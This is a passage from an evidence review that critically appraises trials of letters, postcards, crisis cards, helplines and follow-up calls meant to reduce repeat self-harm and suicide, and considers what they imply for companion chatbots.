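If the comparison is sound, the letters reduced attempts by 5% at most. That figure could hide a larger benefit, because the department can count only the attempts it hears about, and it would hear about more of them if the letters brought people into its clinics.

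The finding that letters increased the use of care is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Fewer letter recipients than non-recipients used mental health care, and the difference reverses only after adjustment. Some of that adjustment is clearly right, because recipients had also used less care in the year before they called. But the model also adjusts for the pandemic, and every recipient called after the pandemic began. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the smaller number of people who called during the pandemic and got no letters. Many of them probably called in its first months, when clinics had cut back on appointments, which would make letters look more effective at bringing people into care than they are. The researchers had planned to use a stronger method, which compares changes over time in the two groups, but dropped it because the groups had not been following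 parallel trends.

A later analysis examined whether the letters helped veterans at higher risk, since an average over all callers might hide an effect in this group. According to MDedge's *What Effect Can a ‘Caring Message’ Intervention Have?*, it covered 186,514 callers, of whom 12.9% had a recent psychiatric admission, a recent suicide-related event or a high-risk flag from the department's prediction program. It found no association between letters and suicide-related events or deaths from all causes. Letters were associated with higher use of outpatient mental health care, whether or not a veteran had signs of raised risk. Both analyses concern the same programme, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one. In 2024 the researchers said they would soon begin a study of deaths by suicide, according to University of Washington's *Caring letters show mixed results for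 veterans in crisis*.

Only 70 people in the main analysis opted out of the letters, fewer than one in a thousand, whereas 3% of Motto's patients had asked him to stop. In Boston University's *Sending ‘Caring Letters’ to Prevent Veteran Suicide*, one veteran says that a letter "made me feel like maybe someone's finally listening to me". The department posted 543,353 such letters in the first year. People can feel heard by a mass mailing, so feeling heard is not good evidence that they are safer.

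### When postcards come with other kinds of contact

Adding more contact has not clearly helped. *Employing crisis postcards with case management in Kaohsiung, Taiwan* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2013) compared 373 people who got a crisis postcard with 388 who did not. The cards did not significantly reduce further attempts over six months. A trial in 23 French hospitals combined cards, phone calls and postcards. *Combining green cards, telephone calls and postcards into an intervention algorithm* (Messiah, Notredame and colleagues, 2019) describes the trial's main result as inconclusive.

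A small trial in Manchester is the only one here in which contact may have made things worse. Kapur, Gunnell and colleagues (2013), in *Messages from Manchester*, gave some of 66 adults a leaflet, two phone calls and a series of letters after self-harm. Within a year, 34.4% of those contacted had harmed themselves again, compared with 12.5% of those in usual care. The difference is about seven people, and chance could easily account for much of it. Another explanation, which Milner and colleagues quote from the trial report, is that the contact made people readier to go to hospital, where researchers would count them. To tell this apart from a real increase in self-harm, researchers would have to ask people about self-harm that never brought them to hospital.

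### What the pooled reviews add

Pooling trials should help when each is too small, but the reviews disagree, mainly because they pool different things. These are their results for repeat self-harm or suicide attempts:

| Review | What it pools | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A 2015 review that Stevens and colleagues cite | Letters, cards and calls: people with any repeat | Odds ratio 0.87 (0.74 to 1.04) |
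| The same review | Three postcard or letter trials: number of repeats | Rate ratio 0.66 (0.54 to 0.80) |
| Skopp and colleagues (2023) | Caring contacts: attempts | Lower at one year, not at two |
| Homan and colleagues (2026) | Brief therapy and contact after an attempt: people with another attempt | Odds ratio 0.72 (0.54 to 0.95) |
| Roncete and colleagues (2026) | Psychosocial help within a month of self-harm: people with any repeat in 6 to 12 months | Odds ratio 0.86 (0.71 to 1.04) |

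The most favourable recent figure comes from *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 36 trials and could pool 23 of them to estimate the effect on further attempts. This figure does not isolate the effect of postcards, because nearly half of the 36 trials tested brief psychotherapy. The review covers only people who had attempted suicide, which excludes trials that recruited people after self-harm of any intent. It includes none of the Newcastle, Christchurch, Tehran, Sydney or US military trials. When Homan and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of remote contact alone on attempts, they found no eligible studies.

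The overall figure is also fragile. Small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished, which skews the published evidence. The trim and fill method estimates how many trials are missing, adds imaginary ones to restore the balance, and recalculates. Here it added four, which weakened the odds ratio to 0.84 (0.61 to 1.15), no longer a significant result. The method is unreliable when trials differ as much as these do, and another test found no significant sign of missing trials, so 0.84 is not a better estimate than 0.72. Still, the recalculation shows that a few unpublished trials could be enough to remove the statistical significance. The abstract rates the certainty of this finding as moderate, while the discussion describes the evidence as mostly low or very low in certainty. The review also lists the Manchester trial among those that found contact effective against self-harm,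 although self-harm in that trial was almost three times as common in the contact group.

Roncete, Farhat and colleagues (2026), in *Acute-Phase Interventions After Self-Harm for Preventing Suicide and Recurrence*, included 60 trials with 22,654 people and found that no type of intervention significantly reduced repeat self-harm. They found fewer suicides after more than a year among people who had received brief contact, with an odds ratio of 0.34 (0.15 to 0.79) across seven trials. That would be a very large effect, but their definition of brief contact includes meetings in person, and the trials include the World Health Organization's study of education and follow-up visits, discussed in its own section below. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, runs from 0.07 to 1.62. In the first year, when the risk is greatest, the pooled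 trials of all psychosocial interventions showed no reduction in suicides.

The two 2026 reviews conflict less than they appear to. Roncete and colleagues found larger effects on repeat self-harm in trials that required suicidal intent, and Homan and colleagues included only trials with that requirement. In Tehran, too, suicide attempts fell while self-injury did not. Brief contact may do more for people who wanted to die than for people who harm themselves for other reasons. But this comparison is between trials that also differ in country, age and treatment, and nobody has tested the idea within a single trial.

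Most of these estimates are slightly below 1, and most of the intervals include 1. The evidence is consistent with a reduction of perhaps 10% to 15% in the odds that someone harms themselves again, but also with no reduction. The pooled rate ratio of 0.66 looks more impressive because it counts events rather than people, so it has the same problem with frequent repeaters as the Newcastle result. Event counts are useful to a hospital manager who wants fewer visits, but the share of people who harm themselves again is a better guide to whether a message will keep a given person safe.

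### Why a postcard or text might work

Motto's letters both expressed interest and offered a way to ask for help. Later trials have varied these two elements but have not settled which one matters. The Sydney texts did not allow replies, so any benefit did not come from someone writing back, but they did list phone numbers. The veterans' envelopes contained a resource card, which some recipients said they had used to find care.

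The Newcastle trial offers some evidence against the idea that contact works by bringing people into treatment. If treatment explained the fall in self-poisoning, psychiatric admissions should have risen, but they fell by a third. Carter and colleagues point out that outpatient visits, which they did not measure, might still have increased. They also doubt that postcards would work in a hospital that treated patients badly. On this view, a card can't replace good care but reminds people of it, and every patient in Newcastle had already had a full assessment and a referral for aftercare.

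None of these trials tested whether recipients who came to feel more connected were less likely to harm themselves. *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention*, a trial protocol published in August 2025, comes closer. The trial will send texts to veterans and service members under stress, with 510 participants including a comparison group. Short, repeated surveys will track whether participants feel that they matter to others, feel connected or feel trapped. The main outcomes are suicidal urges and the wish to live or die, so the trial may show how messages change people's feelings but not whether they prevent attempts.

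It will also not show whether it matters that recipients can reply. No trial described here randomised people to texts they could or could not reply to. This is the most important gap for companion chatbots, which mostly reply to what users write.

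## Help on demand: the Bristol crisis card and frequent callers

A crisis card gives people a phone number to ring if they want help, whereas postcards and texts arrive whether or not people ask for them. Of the kinds of contact that researchers have tried after self-harm, the card is the closest in form to a chatbot, because in both cases the user has to start the conversation.

### A number to ring at any hour

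Evans, Morgan and colleagues (1999), in *Crisis telephone consultation for deliberate self-harm patients*, describe a trial in Bristol with 827 patients whom hospitals had admitted after self-harm. All of them got usual care, which ranged from advice to a psychiatric admission. A random half also got a green card that let them phone an on-call psychiatrist, in practice a junior doctor, at any hour for six months. At the end of that time the card had made no clear difference to how many people harmed themselves again (odds ratio 1.20, confidence interval 0.82 to 1.75). The team then followed the patients for a full year:

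| People who harmed themselves again within a year | Card | Usual care alone | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 90 of 417 (21.6%) | 77 of 410 (18.8%) | 1.19 (0.85 to 1.67) |
| No self-harm before the trial | 30 (13.6%) | 31 (15.0%) | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.52) |
| Earlier self-harm | 60 (30.9%) | 45 (22.5%) | 1.54 (0.98 to 2.42) |

The top row is the most reliable, and it suggests that a large benefit is unlikely. If the card reduced the odds of further self-harm at all, the reduction was probably no more than 15%.

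The bottom row doesn't show that the card harmed people with a history of self-harm, because the interval just includes 1. The test for a difference between the two subgroups matters more. It gave p = 0.12, so if the card had the same effect on everyone, a gap at least this wide would still appear about one time in eight. This is weak evidence that the subgroups responded differently, so the overall result is probably the better guide to both. For people with earlier self-harm, the evidence against a benefit is still stronger than the evidence for harm, because their interval excludes all but a very small benefit.

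Among first-timers the odds ratio was 0.64 at six months, when the card expired, and 0.89 at a year. Neither figure is significant, so the lower ratio at six months may have been due to chance. Or perhaps the card protected them only while it was valid.

### The 70 people who called

Only 70 of the 417 card holders phoned in the six months, most of them once and one 16 times. About 34 of the 70 callers (49%) harmed themselves again, compared with 56 of the other 347 card holders (16%). The callers' odds of harming themselves again were nearly five times those of the card holders who did not phone (odds ratio 4.91, 2.83 to 8.50).

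The obvious explanation is that people in more danger were more likely to call. The Bristol team also raised the possibility that the calls left some people feeling rejected and so increased their risk. A person who rings at night and gets a hurried junior doctor they have never met might well feel worse afterwards.

Randomisation helps a little in choosing between these explanations, because it applies to the whole card group. If the callers had repeated at the usual-care rate, about 13 would have harmed themselves again, but the actual number was 21 higher. If the calls caused all 21 extra cases and the card made no difference to anyone else, the whole card group should also have had about 21 more cases than expected. It had about 12 more. Card holders who never called did slightly better than patients in usual care, as we would expect if the people at highest risk were the ones who called.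 But by chance, the excess of 12 could easily have been zero or more than 21, so the trial can't rule out that some calls did harm.

A later study of a French service found the same pattern. *The association between reattempted suicide and incoming calls to the brief contact* (Rusé, Clenet and colleagues, 2023) followed 579 people in Toulouse who had attempted suicide and then joined VigilanS, a programme that phones patients and gives them a number to call. Of the 107 who called in, 35.5% made another attempt within six months, compared with 14.1% of the rest. Callers' odds of another attempt were still 2.9 times as high (1.7 to 4.6) after adjustment for earlier attempts and for borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves unstable emotions and often repeated self-harm.

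Rusé and colleagues interpret a call as a way of signalling that an attempt may follow. Some patients also rang to report an attempt they had just made, and staff sent help. In those cases the call cannot have caused the attempt, and it may have been the only reason the hospital heard of it. A service judged by how its callers fared would therefore look dangerous even if it was saving lives. The same applies to a chatbot whose heaviest users are also its most suicidal.

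### Why the card had looked promising

Before the Bristol trial, Morgan and Jones reported on a smaller one in *Secondary Prevention of Non-Fatal Deliberate Self-Harm* (1993). After a year, patients with a green card had significantly less "actual or seriously threatened" self-harm and had made far fewer demands on services. The National Collaborating Centre for Mental Health's *Self-Harm* (2012), an English guideline that has since been replaced, pooled the two trials and found a risk ratio of 0.83, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.97, which includes both a large reduction in risk and a near doubling.

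The trials differed in ways that could explain the conflict. The earlier one had only 212 patients, all of whom had harmed themselves for the first time, whereas about half of the Bristol patients had harmed themselves before. Its card offered more than the Bristol card, because patients could see a doctor in person and be admitted to a ward if they needed it. Its outcome also included threats of self-harm, so a patient who phoned a psychiatrist instead of arriving at hospital and threatening self-harm would count as a success, even if the card did nothing to prevent actual self-harm.

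The French trial of cards, calls and postcards had an inconclusive overall result, but it gives some support to the idea that cards suit first-timers. Its researchers had decided in advance to give cards only to people who had attempted suicide for the first time. Messiah and colleagues found that 9.8% of those given a card (21 people) made another attempt within 13 to 14 months, compared with 19.5% of first-timers in usual care (42 people). This finding is more credible than one from a subgroup chosen afterwards, but Messiah and colleagues ran the analysis only after the main result proved inconclusive. They also lacked follow-up for 20% of first-timers in usual care and 13% of those with cards.

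By mistake, 18 people with earlier attempts also got a card, and seven of them made another attempt. Messiah and colleagues compared them with patients who had answered a phone call, were keeping to their treatment and were not in crisis, which makes the card look bad. Compared with everyone in usual care who had earlier attempts, about two more people than expected made another attempt. A card may well help after a first attempt, and the evidence that it harms people with earlier attempts is very weak.

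### The Manchester pilot

The Manchester pilot showed the largest apparent harm in any of these trials, although it did not test help on demand because participants received calls and letters without asking for them. The contact group had 41 further episodes of self-harm, compared with seven in the usual-care group. The odds ratio for repeating self-harm at least once was 3.67, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 13.1.

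The contact group started out at higher risk because 67% had harmed themselves before, compared with 53% of the usual-care group. Adjusting for this and other differences raised the odds ratio to 4.35 but widened its interval to 0.9 to 19.8. Only 15 people harmed themselves again, too few for such an adjustment to be reliable.

The researchers designed the pilot to test whether a full trial was feasible, and they urged caution about its results. But they could not exclude a real increase in risk, and they noted that the Bristol card had raised a similar concern. They advised later researchers to record adverse effects, which people are unlikely to do if they assume that friendly contact can't cause harm.

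### A hotline with trained staff

If calls to junior doctors left people feeling rejected, better-trained staff might help more. In *The impact of a telephone hotline on suicide attempts and self-injurious behaviors*, Buronfosse, Robin and colleagues (2024) randomised 315 French patients with borderline personality disorder to usual care with or without a 24-hour hotline. The seven psychologists who answered it had trained in dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for getting through intense distress.

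Over a year, hotline patients averaged 0.41 suicide attempts and usual-care patients 1.18. Buronfosse and colleagues conclude that the hotline is effective. Yet the proportion who made at least one attempt was almost the same (28.9% against 30.6%), so the result depends on a few people with many attempts, as in Newcastle. The self-injury figures are even more skewed. Hotline patients averaged 0.9 episodes and usual-care patients 9.5, but the standard deviation in the usual-care group was 30, so a handful of people must account for most of its episodes. The trial also lost 41.6% of its patients, and the rest recorded their own episodes in a logbook, knowing whether they had the hotline.

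Perhaps its most useful finding is that only 34% of the hotline patients called, although 52% had thought about it. Some may have benefited without calling, since 75% said that having the number had helped them avoid harming themselves. Buronfosse and colleagues suspect that shame and the fear of disturbing someone stopped others from calling, and they suggest regular reminders. Fewer people called in Bristol (17% of card holders) and Toulouse (18% of patients). People are probably less afraid of disturbing a chatbot, which may be its clearest advantage over a phone number on a card.

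### People who call again and again

Crisis lines expect people to call once or a few times, but a small group call constantly. Of the people who use these services, they are probably the closest to an isolated user who talks to a chatbot every night.

Frequent callers' share of a helpline's work depends on the line and the definition. Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues (2016), in *Frequent callers to telephone helplines*, analysed 411,725 calls to Lifeline, Australia's largest helpline, and defined frequent callers as those who rang at a rate of about 20 times a month. They were 3% of callers and made 60% of the calls. In the United States, Mishara and Côté (2024), in *How to Help Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention Helplines*, counted 185 people who rang the national line at least 30 times in October 2020. They were 0.2% of callers and made 7% of the calls, about 61 each. These counts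 treat each phone number as one person, and Mishara and Côté warn that services such as Skype can route many callers through one number.

Frequent callers are often lonely, but some are also in crisis, though staff sometimes see them as only lonely. Pirkis and colleagues surveyed 69 frequent callers to Lifeline. Of these, 59% said they had nobody else to talk to, 86% said they rang regularly to let Lifeline know how they were feeling, and 39% said they were in an immediate crisis. Of the 19 who gave longer interviews, 15 were unable to work. Many frequent callers also see doctors, psychologists or psychiatrists, and many people who confide in chatbots have other care too.

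Frequent callers' suicide risk is hard to measure because each call gives staff another chance to record it. Zeng (2025), in *Literature Review on Frequent Callers*, cites a finding that Lifeline staff had noted suicide as a safety issue for 75.4% of frequent callers, who averaged 95 calls each. Xu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking and Profiling Repeated Users Over Time in Text-Based Counseling*, made a fairer comparison at a Hong Kong service by looking only at each user's first session. In that session, 12 of the 70 most persistent users (17%) were at high or immediate risk, compared with 6% of those who never came back. Those 70 people went on to use 14.5% of the service's sessions.

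### Whether repeated calling helps

Nobody has shown that frequent callers benefit from calling. Mishara and Côté reviewed the research and found no studies of the question, so they listened to calls themselves. They compared the first and last calls that 105 frequent callers made in a month, and found no significant difference in their reasons for calling or their emotions. Within a call, the only significant change was that fewer people were apprehensive at the end than at the start. In a closer study of 24 callers, 15 showed no noticeable change over the month and three improved markedly.

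Without a comparison group, "no change" could mean that the calls were useless or that they kept people from getting worse. Nineteen of the 24 callers appreciated at least one call, often when the helper seemed sincerely interested. But in nearly half of the first and last calls, the counsellor expressed no empathy. Counsellors tended to treat each call as a new crisis and ask what the person would do straight after hanging up, even when the problem was years old. Sixty calls like this do not build a relationship the way two dozen letters from one person might.

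Pirkis and colleagues argue that crisis lines encourage reliance because callers can ring anonymously and without limit. Some interviewees described calling out of habit and being unable to resist the urge. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from 19 interviews, and nobody has compared callers who had unlimited access with similar people who did not. The role of anonymity is particularly uncertain. In Hong Kong, only 39% of the most persistent users came through the anonymous web page, compared with 86% of one-time users. Xu and colleagues suggest that people who want lasting support mind less about being identifiable. The gap may be partly an artefact, since the service recognised web users by their internet address, which changes, so one persistent user could have looked like several occasional ones.

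### Limits, care plans and a named worker

Helplines usually respond to frequent callers by limiting how often or how long they can call. Another approach is to give each frequent caller one named worker. Pirkis and colleagues found only three studies of interventions published up to 2012, which between them had tried both approaches. Callers rang less often or for less time and, to a lesser extent, became less suicidal.

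Fewer calls free the line for others, but they are a poor measure of success because a person may stop calling when they are better or when they have given up. Calls also tend to fall without any intervention. Mishara and Côté found that 45% of one month's frequent callers dropped below 30 calls the next month, and limits set by the service explained only some of these drops. Any intervention that begins when someone passes the threshold will therefore seem to work unless there is a comparison group.

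Limits can also be applied badly. In *Experiences and views of people who frequently call emergency ambulance services*, a British interview study from 2023, one person described ringing a health line up to 44 times a month when feeling suicidal or in need of support. This person said that call handlers hung up once the system had flagged the caller as a frequent one. If rejection explains any of the Bristol result, this is the kind of response to avoid. Helplines can justify limits by the need to answer other people, but a chatbot has no queue, so a limit on its use would have to benefit the user. No helpline study has properly measured whether limits do.

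Mishara and Côté would rather write a care plan around each caller's needs, let people keep talking to their favourite helpers where possible, and check suicide risk on every call. Xu and colleagues also favour scheduled sessions with the same counsellor. Pirkis and colleagues make the most detailed proposal. They would give each frequent caller a specially trained worker and agreed times to talk, perhaps tapering from daily to monthly, while keeping the ordinary line open for emergencies. They wanted a randomised trial before the model was widely adopted, partly because callers might use both services and come to rely on the helpline more. Nine years later, Zeng's review still described it as a proposed model.

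## Contact that checks on people and refers them to care

The scheduled calls that Pirkis and colleagues proposed for frequent callers resemble a service that began in northern Italy in 1988, whose staff phoned older people about twice a week. Unlike someone who sends a postcard, someone who phones can find out how the person is doing and arrange help if the answer is worrying.

### Twice-weekly calls in Veneto

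The service ran in the Veneto region and had two parts. TeleHelp was an alarm device that alerted a network of helpers. TeleCheck was a short, informal phone call in which trained, paid staff asked what the person needed and offered emotional support. Users could also call the staff at any hour. A user would get about 100 calls a year, whereas Motto's patients got 24 letters over five years.

Between 1988 and 1998, 18,641 people aged 65 or over joined. Family doctors and social workers typically referred them because they were disabled, isolated or mentally ill, or were waiting for a place in care. They were 80 years old on average; 84% were women and 73% lived alone.

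The researchers had no control group, so they compared users with the general population. They took the suicide rates in Veneto for each sex and marital status and worked out how many users would have died by suicide at those rates:

| | Expected suicides | Observed suicides | Observed as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 12.0 | 2 | 17% (2% to 60%) |
| Men | 8.9 | 4 | 45% (12% to 115%) |
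| Everyone | 20.9 | 6 | 29% (12% to 63%) |

The researchers' count of suicides included one death that was not legally a suicide and one person who had already left the service, while official statistics tend to miss some suicides among older people. These differences make the service look less effective than it may have been.

The comparison also makes the service look more effective than it probably was. The expected figures rest partly on a suicide rate for divorced women of 424 per 100,000 a year, about 33 times the rate for widows. Divorced women accounted for 1.5% of the time women spent in the service but 35% of the women's expected suicides. A rate that high is probably an error or the result of very small numbers. If divorced people of each sex had the same risk as widowed people, the expected total would fall to about 15, and the observed number would be 39% of that (14% to 85%).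 The reduction would still be large, but much less certain.

The 11-year result is also only partly a replication, because it includes the four years already covered by *Lower suicide rates associated with a Tele-Help/Tele-Check service for the elderly* (1995). That paper reported one suicide against 7.44 expected. The seven later years add about five suicides against 13 expected.

Six deaths are too few to show that the calls worked less well for men, though many readers have concluded that the service protects women but not men. If the calls worked equally well for both sexes, a split at least this favourable to women would still occur about one time in five. El Nimr and Salib (2003), in *Telephone support and suicide prevention*, warned that a fall in total suicides can hide a failure to reach older men, who seldom ask for help even by phone. That warning is reasonable, especially since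 living alone was linked to suicide mainly among men in the cohort studies.

The lack of randomisation matters more than any of this. Family doctors rated 22% of users as depressed, compared with 2% of older people in the area, and the researchers argued that this made the low suicide rate more impressive. However, users had a doctor or social worker who knew about their troubles, and they had agreed to an alarm and regular calls, which a person who intends to die may well refuse. Nobody can tell how much of the difference in suicide rates comes from who joined.

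The service had a waiting list, so its managers could have chosen at random who joined first. A smaller study used the list to compare 299 people who had used the service for at least six months with 275 who were waiting or had just joined. The established users had lower depression scores, fewer hospital admissions and fewer requests for home visits. The comparison accounts for differences in who gets referred, but it leaves out people who quit within six months, and the study did not measure suicide.

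### Friendly calls to lonely people

Randomised trials have since tested calls to lonely older people, though they measured loneliness and mood. In *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness* (Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues, 2021), 16 young people, nearly all students, phoned 120 clients of a Texas meal-delivery organisation for four weeks. Another 120 clients got no calls. The callers had an hour's training in conversation and were told to listen and to ask about whatever the person brought up. They phoned on five days in the first week, then let people choose how often to be called, and 58% chose to keep getting five calls a week.

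Loneliness fell from 6.5 to 5.2 on a scale from 3 to 9 among people who got calls, and from 6.5 to 6.3 among those who did not. On a second loneliness scale, the difference was small and not significant. Depression and anxiety scores also fell. People's social networks did not grow, so the calls seem to have made them feel less lonely without giving them more friends. The final assessment came as the calls ended, so the trial can't show whether the benefit lasted. People may also have given more cheerful answers because they had just had a month of kind attention.

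Even these friendly calls included some checking. When someone mentioned a problem with safety, food or money, the caller told the organisation's staff, who followed it up. This happened 34 times in four weeks.

*Layperson-Delivered Telephone-Based Behavioral Activation* (Kwok, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial in Hong Kong that compared three kinds of phone call. Volunteers aged 50 to 70, who were lonely themselves, made eight half-hour calls to each of 1,151 poor and lonely people who lived alone. One group got befriending calls, with chat about the weather, television or the news. A second group learned to plan rewarding activities, and a third learned mindfulness.

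Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a Hong Kong trial in *Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being*. After a year, people taught by phone to plan activities or practise mindfulness were less lonely than those who received befriending calls. The difference was about 0.7 points on a scale from 20 to 80, a quarter of what the researchers treat as the smallest meaningful improvement, and 61% of participants had dropped out by then. More people completed at least six calls in the befriending group (77%) than in the activity-planning group (63%) or the mindfulness group (48%), although pandemic restrictions had delayed the mindfulness calls. *Nurse-led pathways for loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a 2026 review, cites this trial in arguing that services should specify what happens in a call as well as how often to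 make one. The argument is sensible, but the difference between the groups is too small to give it much support. The trial also had no group without calls, so it can't show whether befriending helped.

Longer programmes have had mixed results. In *Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation Through the HELPeN Telephone-Call Program*, Hernández-López, García-González and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 119 older people in Spain to either weekly calls from nursing students for nine months or no calls. Loneliness and depressive symptoms improved relative to the group without calls, but quality of life did not. The review *Using information and communication technology learnings to alleviate social isolation* describes a trial of weekly volunteer calls that found no difference in loneliness. So many volunteers dropped out that many participants never got regular calls, a problem software would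 not have.

None of these trials could have detected an effect on suicide. At the suicide rate expected in Veneto, researchers would have to repeat the Texas trial about 200 times before expecting one suicide. The Hong Kong team also excluded anyone who had thought about suicide in the previous three months. There can therefore be good evidence that a program of calls or a chatbot eases loneliness, but no evidence about how it affects people at risk of suicide.

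### An hour of information and nine contacts

The World Health Organization (WHO) ran the only large randomised trial here that chose death by suicide as its main outcome. *Effectiveness of brief intervention and contact for suicide attempters* (Fleischmann, Bertolote and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial, which enrolled 1,867 people treated after a suicide attempt at hospitals in Brazil, India, Sri Lanka, Iran and China. Usual care at these hospitals meant treating the physical injury and sending the patient home, typically with no psychiatric assessment or referral.

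Half the patients also had a one-hour session near the time of discharge. A clinician described suicidal behaviour as a sign of distress, explained what raises and lowers risk, and discussed other ways of coping and where to get help. Staff with clinical experience then phoned or visited nine times over 18 months, for about five minutes each time, with five of those contacts in the first 11 weeks. They asked how patients felt and whether they needed support, and referred them for more intensive treatment where it existed.

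| | Session and contacts | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| People randomised | 922 | 945 |
| Lost to follow-up | 50 | 118 |
| Deaths by suicide | 2 (0.2%) | 18 (2.2%) |
| Deaths from other causes | 9 (1.0%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| People who made another attempt | 7.6% | 7.5% |

The death percentages cover the 1,699 people the researchers could follow. The odds ratio for suicide is 0.10, with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.45, so even at the upper end, contact would have more than halved the odds. No other randomised trial of low-intensity contact in this report found so large an effect on deaths, so the reasons for it need close examination.

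The unequal losses probably don't explain the result, though they are the most visible weakness. Of the 118 people lost from usual care, 83 had made a life-threatening attempt, compared with 10 of the 50 lost from the contact group. Losing so many of its most endangered patients would tend to make usual care look safer than it was. The difference would lose statistical significance only if about six of the 50 people lost from the contact group had died by suicide and none of the 118 lost from usual care had.

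How the trial determined cause of death is a more serious problem. The researchers usually relied on relatives to report it, since some sites had no official records. Families often conceal a suicide, and they might find it harder to admit one to a clinician who had been phoning for months. The contact group did have more deaths reported as due to other causes, nine against four, although chance could easily explain the difference. Counting deaths from any cause avoids this problem. There were 11 in the contact group and 22 in usual care (p = 0.037), which still favors contact, but by a factor of two instead of ten. Homan and colleagues rate the trial as at high risk of bias.

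A later paper, *Repetition of Suicide Attempts Data from Emergency Care Settings* (2010), reports the finding on repeat attempts. It is hard to see how contact could prevent nine out of ten suicides but no attempts, unless perhaps it made attempts less dangerous. A simpler explanation is that staff asked the contact group about new attempts up to nine times, but asked the usual-care group only once, after 18 months, when people may have forgotten or preferred not to say. The usual-care group had only about three people with another attempt for each suicide, compared with eight attempts per death in the Swedish study of depressed patients, which suggests that the researchers missed some attempts.

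The effects on suicides and attempts also seem to differ in *Methods and efficacy of social support interventions in preventing suicide* (2021), which pooled randomised trials. The risk ratio was 0.48 for suicides (0.27 to 0.85) and 0.88 for attempts (0.73 to 1.07). But the intervals overlap, so a reduction of about a fifth in both would fit the data.

### Matching the contact to the patient in France

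ALGOS, a French trial of cards, calls and postcards, grew out of an earlier trial of phone calls. In that earlier trial, 12% of patients whom a psychologist reached a month after a suicide attempt made another attempt within about a year, against 21.6% of the control group (Vaiva, Walter and colleagues, 2011, *ALGOS*). This comparison overstates the benefit, because people who answer the phone differ from people who don't. Nearly a third of all repeat attempts in the trial happened before the one-month call.

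In ALGOS, the team gave a crisis card to people who had made a first attempt and phoned everyone else between 10 and 21 days after theirs. What happened next depended on the call:

| Outcome of the call | Response |
|---|---|
| The treatment plan was working, or the crisis had eased | No further contact |
| The person was struggling or had dropped the plan | The psychologist suggested a new plan and began arranging it during the call; postcards followed |
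| The person was at high risk | The psychologist asked them to return to the emergency department, where a doctor was expecting them; postcards followed |
| No answer after three tries on different days | Postcards for the next few months |

If someone at high risk refused to go, the psychologist called their family doctor or a mobile emergency team. The family doctor also received a report of every call, including failed ones. These steps come close to a full handover, in which a person in danger is passed to a human helper and someone checks that the helper reached them. Because a doctor was expecting the patient, someone could notice if they didn't arrive.

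Vaiva, Berrouiguet and colleagues (2018), in *Combining Postcards, Crisis Cards, and Telephone Contact Into a Decision-Making Algorithm*, found that 12.8% of the contact group made another attempt within six months, compared with 17.2% in usual care. The risk ratio was 0.74 (0.54 to 1.01), just short of statistical significance. Over 13 months, three people in the contact group and eight in usual care died by suicide, a difference that could be due to chance. The team designed the trial to detect a near halving of repeat attempts, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

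Vaiva and colleagues emphasise a significant result for a combined outcome, which counts a person as doing badly if they attempted suicide again or the researchers lost touch with them. This is weak evidence that the contact made people safer, because people who have had calls and postcards from a hospital are easier to keep in a study, whether or not they are any less suicidal.

Usual care in France was also far better than in the WHO trial, since it included an emergency appointment within two days for people sent home. In ALGOS, psychologists reached only 67% of those due a call. The people they didn't reach were more likely to have an alcohol or drug problem (37% against 23%), so they may have needed the calls most.

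One scheduled call may be too few, but more calls do not guarantee a lasting effect. In Sabadell, Spain, hospital staff phoned patients six times in the year after a suicide attempt. Repeat attempts fell that year relative to those in the town of Terrassa, where patients got no calls, but the benefit did not persist over five years.

### Safety plans with follow-up calls

A safety plan is a short list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to call, written with the person at risk. Major guidelines in Britain and the United States recommend it. Follow-up calls let a helper ask whether the plan is working and revise it, so the two are an obvious combination to test.

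There is little randomised evidence on combining a safety plan with follow-up phone calls. Only one of the 36 trials that Homan and colleagues reviewed did so, and it was a feasibility trial with 48 patients. A large American study in veterans' emergency departments found less suicidal behaviour and more use of outpatient care among patients who got both. But it compared hospitals that offered both with hospitals that didn't, so differences between the hospitals could account for some of the benefit.

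A related programme shows why randomised replication matters. It combines three or four long therapy sessions after an attempt with about six later contacts by post or other remote means. Homan and colleagues list its first trial, from 2016, as effective and two later trials as ineffective. Pooling the four trials of this kind gives an odds ratio for further attempts of 0.96, with an interval from 0.28 to 3.32, which is consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase in the odds.

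### Warmth, checking or a route into care

Warmth has the best randomised evidence, but only for loneliness and mood. The Texas callers had almost no training and followed no therapeutic method, yet the people they called felt better after a month. Fleischmann and colleagues similarly believe their result came from regular contact, which served as a temporary support network and made patients feel seen and heard. They did not measure whether patients felt this way. Veterans who got mass-mailed letters did feel heard, but the letters produced no visible fall in suicide attempts.

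Contact that includes referral seems more likely to work by getting people into care, but the evidence for this is surprisingly poor. In the WHO trial, 5.7% of the contact group and 5.0% of the usual-care group used professional psychological services. Homan and colleagues pooled six trials and found no reliable increase in the use of mental health care (odds ratio 2.25, 0.71 to 7.17). Allowing for small unpublished trials lowered the odds ratio to 1.09. Referral can work only where care is available, and several of the WHO hospitals had little to offer. The Veneto researchers did not report how many users went on to treatment, so the calls may have helped directly or by uncovering depression that a doctor then treated.

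The effect of checking on people is the hardest to isolate. In both studies with large apparent reductions in deaths, someone regularly asked participants how they were and could act on the answer. But participants also got more direct contact than a postcard provides. One study was not randomised, and the other had a high risk of bias. ALGOS had the most detailed procedure for acting on what a caller learned, but its results were inconclusive.

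A trial could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same number of friendly calls. Callers would also ask a randomly chosen half of the participants about suicidal thoughts, and refer those who needed it. None of the studies here did this. A companion chatbot could provide the friendly contact on its own, but it would need staff to take the referrals. The Texas callers had such staff at the organisation that delivered the meals.

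## What crisis lines achieve and which calls go well

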